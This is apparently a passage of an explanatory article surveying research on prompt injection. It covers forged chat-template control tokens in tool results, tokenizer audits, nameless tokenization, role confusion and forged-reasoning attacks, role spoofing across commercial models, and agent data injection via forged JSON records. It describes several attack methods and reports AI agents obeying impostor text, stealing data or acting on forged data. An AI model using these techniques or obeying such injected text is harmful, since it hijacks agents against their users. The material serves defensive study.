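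The attack can work even if the model makes no mistake. If the model goes back to the most recent control token and reads the role that follows, it finds "user". *Embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a model looks up for its tokens, don't help. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) points out that a marker typed into untrusted text gets the same embedding as a genuine one. The model also receives each token's position, but that doesn't show who wrote the token. Refusal training doesn't help because the request itself is acceptable, as managers are allowed to cancel lunches.

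Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, trace the problem to one program doing two jobs. The template must be able to produce control tokens, and message content must not, but the same tokenizer handles both. They state the condition for safety as

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t that an attacker could write,

where E(t) is the set of token numbers the tokenizer produces from t, C is the set of reserved numbers the template uses, and ∅ is the empty set. In words, no text may produce a reserved token. The lunch assistant fails this condition because C contains 900 and the tokenizer turns @@OPEN@@ into 900. Keeping the marker secret isn't an option for open models, whose developers publish the template along with the model.

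### How much forged boundaries help an attacker

*ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) tested forged message markers on AI agents by putting instructions in the results of an agent's tools, first as plain text and then wrapped in the target model's own chat template. The template raised the average attack success rate across six open models from 5.18% to 32.05% on AgentDojo. On InjecAgent, a benchmark that checks whether an agent calls a tool chosen by the attacker, the average rose from 15.13% to 45.90%.

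The effect of wrapping varied widely between models. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 never followed the plain instruction but followed the wrapped one in 57.3% of cases, while Grok-2's rate rose only from 16.5% to 17.7%. Chang and colleagues suggest that Grok-2's template, which has little more than a light separator between messages, makes a forged boundary less effective. That can't be the whole explanation, because on AgentDojo wrapping roughly tripled Grok-2's rate, from 6.1% to 19.3%.

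The attacks also interfered with users' tasks. On AgentDojo, Qwen-3 completed 50.9% of these tasks under the plain-text attack and 28.3% under the forged-template attack.

A forged marker has an appearance and, if the tokenizer converts it, a reserved token number. Chang and colleagues sent text to their models through a hosted service, so their main results combine the effects of both. They also rewrote the templates of three models in characters that look nearly the same to a person, and the success rate fell to about that of plain text (from 51.4% to 0.3% for GPT-oss, for example). But this changed both the text and the tokens, so the test can't separate their effects.

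### The audit of 256 tokenizers

Yang and colleagues checked how many tokenizers allow the forgery. They started with the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They dropped 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenizers would not load without running code supplied with the model, which left 256. They ran sample conversations through each model's template to see which control tokens it produced, then put the matching characters in a user message.

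All 256 tokenizers turned text in a user message into a reserved token, and all but one also did so through the function that serving software normally calls to fill in the template.

The usual advice is to turn on an option that splits reserved markers in message content into ordinary tokens. Every tokenizer in the audit offers this option, but text could still forge markers in 145 of them (56.6%) with it on. The option affects only tokens that the model's configuration labels "special". Developers often register the markers around tool calls, tool results and passages of reasoning without that label, so the tokenizer still converts matching text into those markers.

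Suppose @@OPEN@@ has the label but @@RESULT@@, which surrounds the output of a tool, does not. With the option on, the attacker can no longer forge a message from the manager. But he can still end the email early and add a fake second tool result, perhaps a calendar search showing that the lunch has moved to Friday. Agents get most of their outside text through tools, so the option leaves a gap where they are most exposed.

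Whoever configures the tokenizer chooses the label, and the choice varies mostly by developer. With the option on, an attacker could still forge a control token in 84.7% of the 59 Qwen tokenizers and 72.2% of the 18 from DeepSeek, but in none of the 16 from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) reached a similar figure in a second count. Many models share a tokenizer, so they grouped 400 popular chat models into 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these, the option leaves at least one tool or reasoning marker that an attacker could use. Those 33 configurations cover 255 of the 400 models, so the gap looks somewhat larger when counted by model than by configuration.

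Both counts cover models that people can download and run themselves. A product that uses a forgeable tokenizer isn't necessarily vulnerable, because a hosted service may reject messages that contain reserved markers, or a developer may clean the text first. But when Zhan and colleagues tested six markers in version 0.11.0 of vLLM, it passed all six to the model as reserved tokens, whether they were in a user message or a tool result.

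### Nameless tokenization

The repair that Yang and colleagues propose gives the two jobs to two separate programs. They call it nameless tokenization because the reserved tokens keep their numbers but lose their names, meaning that no string of characters leads to them any more. It works as follows:

1. Make a copy of the tokenizer. Like the original, it has a table of reserved markers that it consults before doing anything else.
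2. Empty the table, and remove the step that automatically adds markers at the start or end of a text. The copy has the same vocabulary as the original and splits ordinary text in the same way.
3. Fill in the chat template with a placeholder where each message will go. Any reserved marker in the result must come from the template, because there is no message text in it yet.
4. Replace those markers with their token numbers directly.
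5. Put the messages back and run all the remaining text through the copy, in stretches as long as possible, so that the start of a message doesn't change how the text around it splits.

In the lunch example, the template's @@OPEN@@ becomes token 900 in the fourth step. The attacker's @@OPEN@@ becomes several ordinary tokens in the fifth step, perhaps one each for "@@", "OPEN" and "@@". The model can still read the characters, but they no longer open a message.

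This satisfies the condition E(t) ∩ C = ∅ without anyone listing the texts an attacker might write. Yang and colleagues tested this on 16,415 generated variations of reserved markers. Without a defence, 27.3% produced a reserved token, compared with 5.1% with the usual option on and none with nameless tokenization.

Emptying the table is enough only if nothing else can produce the reserved tokens. Zhan and colleagues, who built a similar encoder, found that the model Kimi-K2 keeps five of its tool markers in the base vocabulary, where the ordinary splitting procedure could also produce them. They had to exclude those five tokens another way. They also warn against bypassing the table by calling the inner part of the tokenizer directly. This seems to work on the plain characters that a developer would test with, but it drops leading spaces and returns nothing for emoji.

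The guarantee also covers only the conversion from text to tokens, so it doesn't stop a caller who can submit token numbers directly. An instruction in plain language, with no markers, also passes through unchanged.

### The cost of filtering instead

A developer could search for the markers and remove them. *SPILLWAY* (2026), a defence for agents that use tools, uses rules to do this, replacing a forged message and the text inside it with its own marker. In tests by Yang and colleagues, filters that listed the reserved markers blocked all 16,415 variations, as did nameless tokenization.

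Filters sometimes remove text that people need. A programmer might paste in a log and ask why @@OPEN@@ appears in it twice. Yang and colleagues wrote 200 questions of this kind, in which a model had to copy a block of text containing the model's own markers, name the first marker, count the markers, or replace each with "REDACTED". Models answered 2.2% of the questions correctly when a filter had deleted the markers, about 23–24% when it had replaced them with something else, and 59.9% with nameless tokenization.

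With no defence, the score was only 8.5%. A model that copies a marker exactly may produce the reserved token that ends its message, which cuts off the answer. So the same confusion can spoil an ordinary request. The questions were artificial, though, and don't show how often real users write about such markers.

Nameless tokenization produced exactly the same tokens as the standard tokenizer for every harmless prompt. Accuracy on ordinary tasks was 88.9%, compared with 89.1% with the standard tokenizer. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to one model whose answers vary slightly from run to run.

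### Attacks that got weaker and one that got stronger

To test how the repair affects attacks, Yang and colleagues gave five open models 296 short tasks, such as deciding whether a film review was positive. Each task's text ended with an instruction to ignore everything else and print a certain phrase. They varied only the marks in front of this instruction, and counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared in the answer.

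| Marks before the instruction | Standard tokenizer | Nameless tokenization |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Misspelled markers | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user message | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result (two models) | 33.1% | 7.4% |

For the forged user message, the table separates the effect of the marker's appearance from that of its token number. With nameless tokenization, adding the markers as ordinary text raised success by 30.4 points, from 62.4% to 92.8%. Turning the same characters into reserved tokens added only 7.1 points more, and almost all of that gain came from one model, Ministral-3-8B, where the reserved tokens added 32.8 points. When Yang and colleagues worded the instruction differently, the average effect was −1.2 points.

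Reserved tokens also had a large effect on the forged tool result attack, but again in only one model. Without them, the attack's success rate on Qwen3.8-27B fell from 66.2% to 14.5%, while on Ministral-3-8B the attack almost never succeeded with either tokenizer. Yang and colleagues argue that a model has no basis for treating text as a tool result unless reserved tokens mark it as one.

The repair, nameless tokenization, made the forged system message more effective. Its average success rate rose from 46.9% to 68.0%, and on Llama-3.1-8B from 25.7% to 90.9%. With the standard tokenizer, the attacker's text ends the user's message, puts the instruction in a system message and then opens another user message. With nameless tokenization, all of this stays inside the user message the model is about to answer. Yang and colleagues think this makes the model more likely to comply. An instruction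 in a separate message just before an empty one may be easier to overlook.

All three filters also raised the average, to between 59.7% and 64.5%, so nameless tokenization isn't unusual in this respect. Not every model got worse, since the rate on Qwen3.8-27B fell from 100% to 71.3%. Still, a repair that makes the two readings agree can help the attacker, because the model may obey under the correct reading.

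The results changed when the system message also told the model to treat the user's message as data and ignore any instructions in it. On Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the success rate of the plain instruction from 63.5% to 4.1%, but the forged user message still succeeded in 98.3% of cases with the standard tokenizer. Nameless tokenization reduced the forged message's success rate to 50.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 99.0% to 23.3% on Ministral-3-8B. Averaged over all five models, the forged message succeeded about 70% of the time with the standard tokenizer and 43% with nameless tokenization. The reserved tokens therefore raised its success rate by roughly 27 points, compared with 7 when the system message lacked the added instruction. GPT-OSS-20B ignored that instruction and obeyed nearly every attack.

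Training can also teach a model to represent instructions and data differently. Yang and colleagues tried nameless tokenization on two models with such training. Against one, called ASIDE, almost no attack succeeded with or without nameless tokenization, but the model's accuracy on harmless tasks was 11.4 points lower than that of a comparable model without the training. In the other, nameless tokenization cut the success rate of the forged user message from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised that of the forged system message from 20.6% to 63.2%.

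### The same characters as different tokens

To isolate the effect of the reserved token more strictly, Zhan and colleagues kept every character of the attack the same and changed only the tokens the model received. A defender can do this because the tokenizer runs on the defender's server. The attacker sends only characters, so they can't choose between the two versions, which look identical in the server's logs.

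The attacks used cases from InjecAgent. In each case, a tool result contained text that closed the tool's message, opened a system message with the attacker's instruction, and then opened a new user message. Zhan and colleagues prepared this text in three ways:

- **Reserved:** The tokenizer turns each forged marker into its reserved token, as it does by default.
- **Split:** The tokenizer turns each forged marker into several ordinary tokens.
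- **Matched:** The forged markers remain reserved tokens, but the tokenizer breaks some ordinary words in the tool result into smaller pieces than usual.

Splitting a marker removes a reserved token and also makes the input longer. If the Reserved version has 200 tokens, including four markers, and each marker splits into six pieces, the Split version has 220. Unusual splits can affect a model by themselves, so a drop in success might come from the 20 extra tokens. The Matched version controls for this by keeping the reserved markers and splitting ordinary words instead, so that it also has 220 tokens.

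The *identity gap* measures what the reserved tokens are worth:

Δ = ASR(Matched) − ASR(Split),

where ASR is the attack success rate. For Llama-3.1-8B and instructions to call a harmful tool, the rates were 97.8% and 39.7%, so

Δ = 97.8 − 39.7 ≈ 58 percentage points.

The Reserved version succeeded in 98.2% of cases, so the extra tokens alone changed the success rate by less than half a percentage point. The table gives the results for both kinds of attack in InjecAgent, with 400 cases of each. The last column gives the gap Zhan and colleagues report, which can differ by a tenth of a point because of rounding.

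| Model | Attack | Reserved | Matched | Split | Identity gap |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful tool | 98.2% | 97.8% | 39.7% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data theft | 99.5% | 99.2% | 49.1% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Harmful tool | 71.5% | 71.1% | 11.1% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data theft | 92.3% | 92.7% | 27.2% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Harmful tool | 85.0% | 84.8% | 26.2% | 58.6 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Data theft | 76.9% | 78.6% | 39.3% | 39.3 |
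| Qwen3-8B | Harmful tool | 84.8% | 83.4% | 75.3% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data theft | 90.9% | 90.0% | 89.5% | 0.5 |

This is close to a pure repair test, since the model, its instructions and even the characters stay the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, well over half of the successful attacks depended on the tokenizer's conversion. But an attacker who knew that the markers would not convert could use plain role labels instead. With those labels, the same instruction succeeded in 51.6% of cases, more often than the Split version. The repair therefore lowers the attack's success rate by rather less than 58 points against an attacker who can switch to plain labels.

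Qwen3-8B was the exception, because it recognised the forged messages from their text, apparently by reasoning about them before it acted. When Zhan and colleagues switched off that reasoning, success in the Split version fell from 75.3% to 35.8% and the gap widened from 8 points to about 50. An earlier study of the same model had found almost no effect, which Zhan and colleagues attribute to a measure that was already near its maximum.

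They also tested why the reserved token is so effective by replacing the embedding at each forged marker while keeping the number of tokens the same. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack's success rate fell from 98.2% to 58.4% with the average embedding of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker, but only to 96.1% with the embedding of a different reserved token. So the attack works nearly as well with another token that the model represents similarly to the one that normally opens a message.

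This preference seems to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Zhan and colleagues compared three models before and after that training, and each favoured the reserved markers more afterwards. During training, these markers appear only at real boundaries between messages, so a model can learn to treat whatever follows one as a new message to act on, which may make forged markers more dangerous.

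The gap was smaller in complete tasks. On AgentDojo, which counts an attack as successful only if the agent reaches the attacker's goal, the gap was 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B. These attacks succeed less often to begin with, so their success rate has less room to fall. In the travel tasks, for example, success on Qwen3-8B fell from 30.2% in the Matched version to 4.7% in the Split version.

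Zhan and colleagues ran another test using only the tool markers that the usual option fails to split. The gaps ranged from 9.4 to 19.9 points in the four models that have such markers. A forged tool result was a weaker attack than a forged system message in all four, but only the forged tool result remains possible after a developer follows the usual advice.

### Why the two estimates differ

Yang and colleagues reported that reserved tokens added 7.1 points, and Zhan and colleagues reported that they added 39 to 66 points in three of four model families. Both teams compared the same characters with and without reserved tokens, but under different conditions.

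| | Yang and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma-4-31B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-3-8B, Qwen3.8-27B, GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B, GLM-4.5, Seed-OSS-36B, Qwen3-8B |
| Location of the forged text | User message | Tool result |
| Role of the forged message | User | System |
| System message | States a simple task | Follows InjecAgent |
| Sign of success | Model prints a phrase | Model calls the attacker's tool |
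| Control for extra tokens | None | Matched version |
| Success with ordinary tokens | 92.8% | 11.1–49.1% (three families with large gaps) |

The choice of models explains little, because both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B and its gap was 0.3 points in one study and 58.2 in the other. The missing control doesn't explain much either. In the main experiment by Zhan and colleagues, the extra tokens changed success by at most 1.7 points, so the first team would probably have got much the same result with a Matched version.

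The choice of task matters more. On the short tasks that Yang and colleagues used, forged markers written as ordinary text succeeded 92.8% of the time on average, so reserved tokens could add at most 7.2 points. They added 7.1. That gain reflects how easily those models obeyed more than how much authority the tokens carry. Getting a model to call an unwanted tool is harder than getting it to print a phrase. On three of the four model families, ordinary text failed at this more than half the time, which left the reserved tokens much more room to help.

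Results with the extra sentence in the system message support this reading. In the study by Yang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B had a gap of 48.3 points with that sentence, not far from the 50 to 58 points that Zhan and colleagues found. The sentence changed only how readily the model followed text in the user's message, while the model, the forged text and the phrase to print stayed the same.

The roles may have contributed too. Forging a user message inside a real user message adds no authority, since the instruction already had the user's, but an instruction in a tool result starts with little authority and can gain a lot. It doesn't seem to need the system message's authority. When Zhan and colleagues forged a user message instead of a system message, the gap shrank by only 2.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B, from 57.7 to 55.2, although it shrank by 25 on GLM-4.5.

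The reserved tokens therefore seem to matter most when a model would otherwise resist the instruction. This is an inference from two sets of results, since neither team ran the other's attack on its own tasks. If it is right, closing the gap in the tokenizer would help developers most if they already have other defences against injected instructions. Without those defences, an attacker could usually succeed with plain text.

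### Attackers who adapt

If forged markers no longer become reserved tokens, an attacker can try other text with a similar effect. Zhan and colleagues tested this against a defence that turns every reserved marker in untrusted text into ordinary tokens. They first tried six simple alternatives, fixed in advance. The best succeeded in 52.8% of cases on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 98.0% for the best attack on the undefended model.

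The attacker could then choose from a much larger set of options, using separate cases to pick the most promising one. The best attack now succeeded in 92.2% of cases. Across the four models, attackers who searched this way had success rates within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of those they achieved without the defence.

None of these attacks produced a reserved token, so the tokenizer's guarantee held. But the assumption that only reserved tokens can act as a boundary for the model was wrong. Zhan and colleagues conclude that a token's authority depends on how the model represents it, and some ordinary text has a representation similar enough to a marker's to act as one. Finding such text takes more effort and requires access to a similar model, which open models give to everyone.

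Edelman and colleagues note that this kind of attack was weaker without real reserved tokens in the study by Zhan and colleagues, but in their own tests, imitation markers still worked on recent models, including closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The tokenizer correctly kept the attacker's text inside the tool's message, so a better tokenizer would not have stopped those attacks.

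## When the model infers structure from appearance

Even if a tokenizer keeps every forged marker out of the sequence, the model may still mistake an outsider's words for the user's. Correct control tokens help only if the model has learned to use them, and it may instead have learned to infer who wrote a message from its style.

Suppose the caterer's email ends with "Could you also find a free hour on Friday?" The caterer is asking the manager for a meeting, and the control tokens around the email identify it as a tool result. But the sentence resembles a user message, because short polite requests mostly come from users and tool results are mostly records and lists. A model that infers the source of text from its wording may mistake the sentence for a request from the manager and start searching her calendar.

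Edelman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidence about who wrote a message. Content cues are its style and meaning. Structural cues are the characters around it, which include real control tokens and ordinary text that resembles them. Only the real tokens are reliable, because an outsider can write everything else.

### Role confusion

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) uses the term "role confusion" for cases in which untrusted text imitates a role and gains that role's authority. The paper starts from a difficulty in interpreting test results. An agent that ignores a web page's instruction to upload a private file may have recognised that the instruction came from a web page, which the paper calls role perception, or it may have recognised a familiar kind of attack regardless of its source, which the paper calls attack memorisation. Role perception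 should also protect the agent against unfamiliar attacks, but memorisation may fail as soon as the attacker asks for something new.

The agent's behaviour looks the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues examined its activations. They used linear probes, the kind of simple classifier that Anthropic trained to detect dangerous requests. Ordinary conversations would have made poor training data, because a probe could have learned to recognise a role from its style instead of its label. They therefore built the data as follows:

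1. Take passages of web text that don't come from conversations.
2. Put each passage inside the labels of five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning. (Reasoning is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.)
3. Record the model's activations at each token.
4. Train the probe to predict the role from those activations.

Each passage appears under all five labels, so its wording doesn't help the probe. For a token t with activations h, the probe's output for the user role is

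Userness(t) = P(user | h),

the probability that the token belongs to a user message. Ye and colleagues define similar measures for the other roles.

Ye and colleagues then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. That figure was 83% without any labels and 85% with the whole conversation inside user labels. In the last case, the probe gave the same text only a 2% probability of coming from the user. The probe had learned from labels alone, yet it responded to style when the labels were missing or wrong. They conclude that the model represents a label and the style that usually goes with it in much the same way, and that style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

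The caterer's request resembles another of their tests, which put users' text from 200 real conversations inside tool labels. Across four open models, average Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%.

### From confusion to obedience

A model could represent the source wrongly and still behave well, so Ye and colleagues tested whether the confusion affects behaviour. They made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file while it summarised a web page. Every attempt used the same command, placed in one of 212 templates, some of which simply stated that the command came from the user. They measured the command's Userness before the agent wrote anything. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of attempts in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

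Userness also predicted success among templates that declared the same role. This makes it less likely that a template might have raised both Userness and compliance for some other reason, such as making the command sound more official.

Their experiments with forged reasoning test the effect of style more directly. Developers train models to act on the conclusions of their own reasoning, so text that passes for reasoning has a lot of influence. For example, a customer might send a shop's AI assistant a passage written like the assistant's private notes, concluding that the assistant may reveal the discount code because the customer is wearing a green shirt. The assistant would have no reason to accept this if it knew the customer had written it.

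Ye and colleagues tested forged reasoning on six OpenAI models that refused nearly all of the same requests without it. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time, and absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% and 63%). When another model rewrote the forged passages in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. On average, the probe put the probability that a forged passage was reasoning at 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's real reasoning. After the rewriting, the average for the forged passages fell to 29%.

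Position can mislead the model as well as style. In a long system prompt, the probe identifies later tokens less and less strongly as system text, and adding more system labels partway through made no difference. Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why instructions in long system prompts lose priority.

The probes covered only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger ones. A probe also shows only that the activations for a command resemble those for a user's text. The link between this resemblance and the attacks' success suggests that the resemblance affects what the model does, but nobody edited the activations to see whether the model's behavior changed.

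### The same request from a user and an impostor

Edelman and colleagues use the term "role spoofing" for attacks that gain control of a model by impersonating the user. In October 2026, they reported testing commercial models with text that was both phrased like a user's request and surrounded by imitation markers, which the tokenizer correctly turned into ordinary tokens.

A model may refuse an injected request because it recognises an outsider's text, or because it would refuse the same request from anyone. To separate these, Edelman and colleagues compared two conditions on more than 100 random pairs of AgentDojo's office tasks for each model. In the control condition, the user gave the model an ordinary task and afterwards asked for the attacker's task as well. In the injection condition, the user gave only the ordinary task, and the attacker's task arrived in a tool result. They then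 calculated

ratio = success when injected ÷ success when the user asks.

The ratio would be 0% for a model that always identified the source correctly and never obeyed outsiders, and about 100% for one that couldn't tell an outsider from the user.

| Model | Ratio | Injected | User asks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
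| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

Four of the six models carried out the attacker's tasks about as often when an impostor gave them as when the user did. Opus 5 probably doesn't follow impostors more often than the user, since the ratio of its two rates is within the margin of error of 100%. The other two models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, still followed the impostor roughly two-thirds as often as the user.

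These tests gave the attacker more freedom than many real tools would. The attacker could put any text into a tool result, and the test software passed it on unescaped. Escaping marks characters such as quotation marks so that a program treats them as content. AgentDojo normally escapes tool results and presents them in YAML, a text format for structured data. Edelman and colleagues argue that their version was still a fair test because the attacker couldn't produce a real control token, so a model that relied on those tokens would have identified the source correctly.

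They also repeated the test under stricter conditions. With AgentDojo's usual YAML, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 86.6%, but they could not get the attack to work on Opus 5. With escaped text in JSON, the ratio was 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping therefore doesn't reliably prevent role spoofing, although whether a particular model resists it can depend on the format of the tool's output.

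In a simpler test of their own, Edelman and colleagues drew the user's and the attacker's tasks from the same list, which included adding a meeting from an email to a calendar. The attack succeeded in at least 98.5% of cases on five models and in 72.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the attacker's requests were ordinary, so the high rates make sense if models resist injections mainly by recognising suspicious requests.

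### Training against one cue

To find out which cues models rely on, Edelman and colleagues gave them conversations and asked whether a phrase came from a tool result. Some conversations had misleading content but no imitation markers. Others had imitation markers around random web text, so the content gave no clue to the source. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitation markers did. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. The results changed with the wording of the question, so they show that models differ but don't rank them reliably.

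They then trained very small models from scratch to see how such habits develop. The "conversations" were random tokens, but user messages and tool results drew their tokens from different distributions, which provided a content cue. Training had three stages:

1. **Pretraining:** 90% of the conversations had no markers, and the rest had markers made of ordinary tokens.
2. **Instruction training:** Every message had real control tokens around it, and its content matched its role.
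3. **Adversarial training:** In half of the conversations, some messages had content typical of the wrong role, and the model learned to respond according to the real control tokens.

After the second stage, the models handled normal conversations almost perfectly and ignored imitation markers, but they were vulnerable to misleading content. The third stage made them resistant to misleading content but vulnerable to imitation markers. An attack that combined both kinds of cue was only slightly less successful after adversarial training than before it. Training had made the models rely more on structure without teaching them to distinguish real structure from imitations.

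A mathematical model in the same paper helps explain this. It uses a number η for how much an imitation marker counts compared with a real one, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (treated as real). The table shows which attacks each rule would withstand.

| How the model finds the source | Misleading content | Imitation markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| From content | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| From the latest marker, real or imitation (η = 1) | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
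| From the latest real marker (η = 0) | Right | Right | Right |

The second and third stages of training contained no imitation markers, so η = 0 and η = 1 give the same answers on that data, and nothing in it favours the correct rule. The two differ only when an attacker adds an imitation marker. Training produced the wrong rule in Edelman and colleagues' small models, though they don't prove that it must.

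They checked the result on Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, by training one copy to resist misleading content and another to resist imitation markers. They tested with attacks that neither copy had seen in training. The figures show how often each version identified the source correctly.

| Test | Original | Trained on content | Trained on markers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
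| Misleading content | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Imitations of Qwen's own markers | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other imitation markers | 0% | 36.2% | 100% |

Training on one kind of cue gave little or no protection against the other. However, this test can't confirm that resistance to content cues makes a large model rely more on markers, because the original model already failed every marker test. In the last column, training on some imitation markers also protected the model against others, which is more encouraging.

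### A probe that compares two readings

An application assigns each message its role, so to detect role spoofing it only needs to find out which role the model has inferred. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent a passage. The model misattributed exactly those injections that fooled it. But asking takes extra computation, and an attacker who expects the question can include instructions on how to answer it. When the researchers tried this, the share of injections detected fell from 100% to 0% on Gemma 4 31B and to 25% on Qwen3.5-27B.

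They then trained a linear probe to predict from the model's activations whether each token belonged to a tool result. The training conversations consisted of random tokens wrapped in real control tokens, so style could not influence the probe. In use, the probe checks each token of a tool result and flags the whole result if the model seems to attribute even one token to someone else. This stops an attacker from hiding an injection by surrounding it with harmless text, which would lower an average score.

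On both models, the probe could detect more than 99% of successful injections without flagging any harmless example. It did better than probes that Edelman and colleagues had trained directly on injections, and it caught every injection in the test that had defeated the approach of asking the model a question. The harmless sample contained about 2,150 runs and conversations, so finding no false alarms is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of about one in 700. That could be a nuisance for an assistant that reads thousands of emails a day.

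The probe detects only role spoofing. If a model correctly attributes a request to the caterer and obeys it anyway, the probe finds no disagreement. Running the probe requires access to the model's activations, which most developers who use a closed model through a paid service don't have. Edelman and colleagues also didn't test the probe against text designed to evade it.

### Agent data injection

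The probe would probably also miss an attack in which the outsider's text imitates other tool data instead of a user's message. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks of this kind, in which the model mistakes an attacker's data for data it has reason to trust.

Suppose the manager asks when the caterer says lunch will arrive. The assistant's mail tool returns each email as a record with a sender and a body. The mail service fills in the sender, but whoever wrote the email controls the body. An outsider sends an email whose body looks like the end of one record and the start of another, with the caterer listed as the sender and 14:00 as the delivery time. A strict JSON parser parses this as one email from the outsider, but the model reads it as two and tells the manager that lunch will arrive at 14:00.

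The outsider's email contains no instruction. The assistant does what the manager asked, but with the wrong data.

Choi and colleagues write the difference from instruction injection, the more familiar form of prompt injection, as two formulas. I is the instruction from the developer and user, D_T is trusted data such as the sender field, D_U is untrusted data such as the body, and D_A is the attacker's text. The sign ∥ means that one text has another embedded in it, and ≈ means that the model's output is almost the same. In instruction injection,

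LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ∥ D_A, (D_T, D_U)).

In agent data injection,

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ∥ D_A, D_U)).

In both instruction injection and agent data injection, the attacker's text always arrives as untrusted data. The model treats that text as part of its instructions in the first attack and as part of the trusted data in the second.

The lunch example fits the definition of a parsing-ambiguity attack. The mail tool, which is the checking component, reads one email, while the model, which is the acting component, reads two. The rules let outsiders write anything in the body of an email, but not in the sender field.

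### Delimiters that a strict parser would reject

SQL injection works only if the attacker's delimiters match the ones the database expects, so escaping them defeats many such attacks. Choi and colleagues found that models often still treat escaped characters as delimiters. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the attack succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases with JSON data. On GPT-5.2, replacing the escaped delimiters with characters that don't match JSON's own hardly changed the result. When the forged text didn't form a complete record, the success rate across the six models fell to between 11.8% and 20.0%. The models seem to respond more to the general look of a record than to particular characters.

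Success rates were higher on simplified web pages, at 33.3% to 100%, but web agents don't usually escape the page text, so the attacker could use the real delimiters. The JSON results are therefore better evidence that a model can misread text a strict parser reads correctly.

Choi and colleagues also tested an agent running on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, with 935 instruction injections and 108 data injections. Instruction injection succeeded in 0.2% of cases without an added defence and in at most 0.7% with any of the defences. The table shows the results for data injection.

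| Added defence | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| None | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, a guard classifier | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck, a model that compares actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT, which plans the actions before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Random endings on field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies, which keeps outside data away from the model that chooses tools | 25.0% |
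| CaMeL with policies on how outside data may be used | 23.1% |
| Progent, which restricts tool calls by rule | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in its strict mode | 0.0% |

Prompt Guard 2 flagged 34.9% of the instruction injections but none of the data injections, which contained no hostile instructions. AlignmentCheck checks for actions that don't fit the user's request, but in a data injection the actions usually do fit.

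The strict version of CaMeL tracks which data influenced each action, including indirectly. It blocked every attack but reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%. With random endings added to field names instead, the agent completed 83.3%. In the lunch example, the application might rename the "sender" field "sender_k4" for this request only. The outsider can't predict the ending, so the forged record would have the wrong field name. This defense failed mostly when the agent processed a whole list, such as when adding up payments, and included the forged item without looking at its field names.

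Real products were vulnerable too. Choi and colleagues got three web agents, including Claude in Chrome, to each click a different button from the one it intended. The same attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gave the parts of a page random identifiers. The researchers also deceived the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

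Asking the user for confirmation gave little protection. Claude in Chrome asked before clicking, but didn't say which button it meant. The coding agents explained what they wanted to do, but based the explanation on the forged data. An assistant that asks "The caterer has moved lunch to 14:00. Shall I update the calendar?" gives the manager no reason to refuse.

### Injection results for newer models

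Developers usually publish a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, with each new model. Recent cards show low rates of successful prompt injection. In July 2026, Anthropic included prompt injection in its safety tests of Opus 5, one of the models that Edelman and colleagues spoofed. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios.

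Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a more general benchmark that gives an attacker 15 attempts. The attacker succeeded at least once in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 5.9% against Sonnet 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

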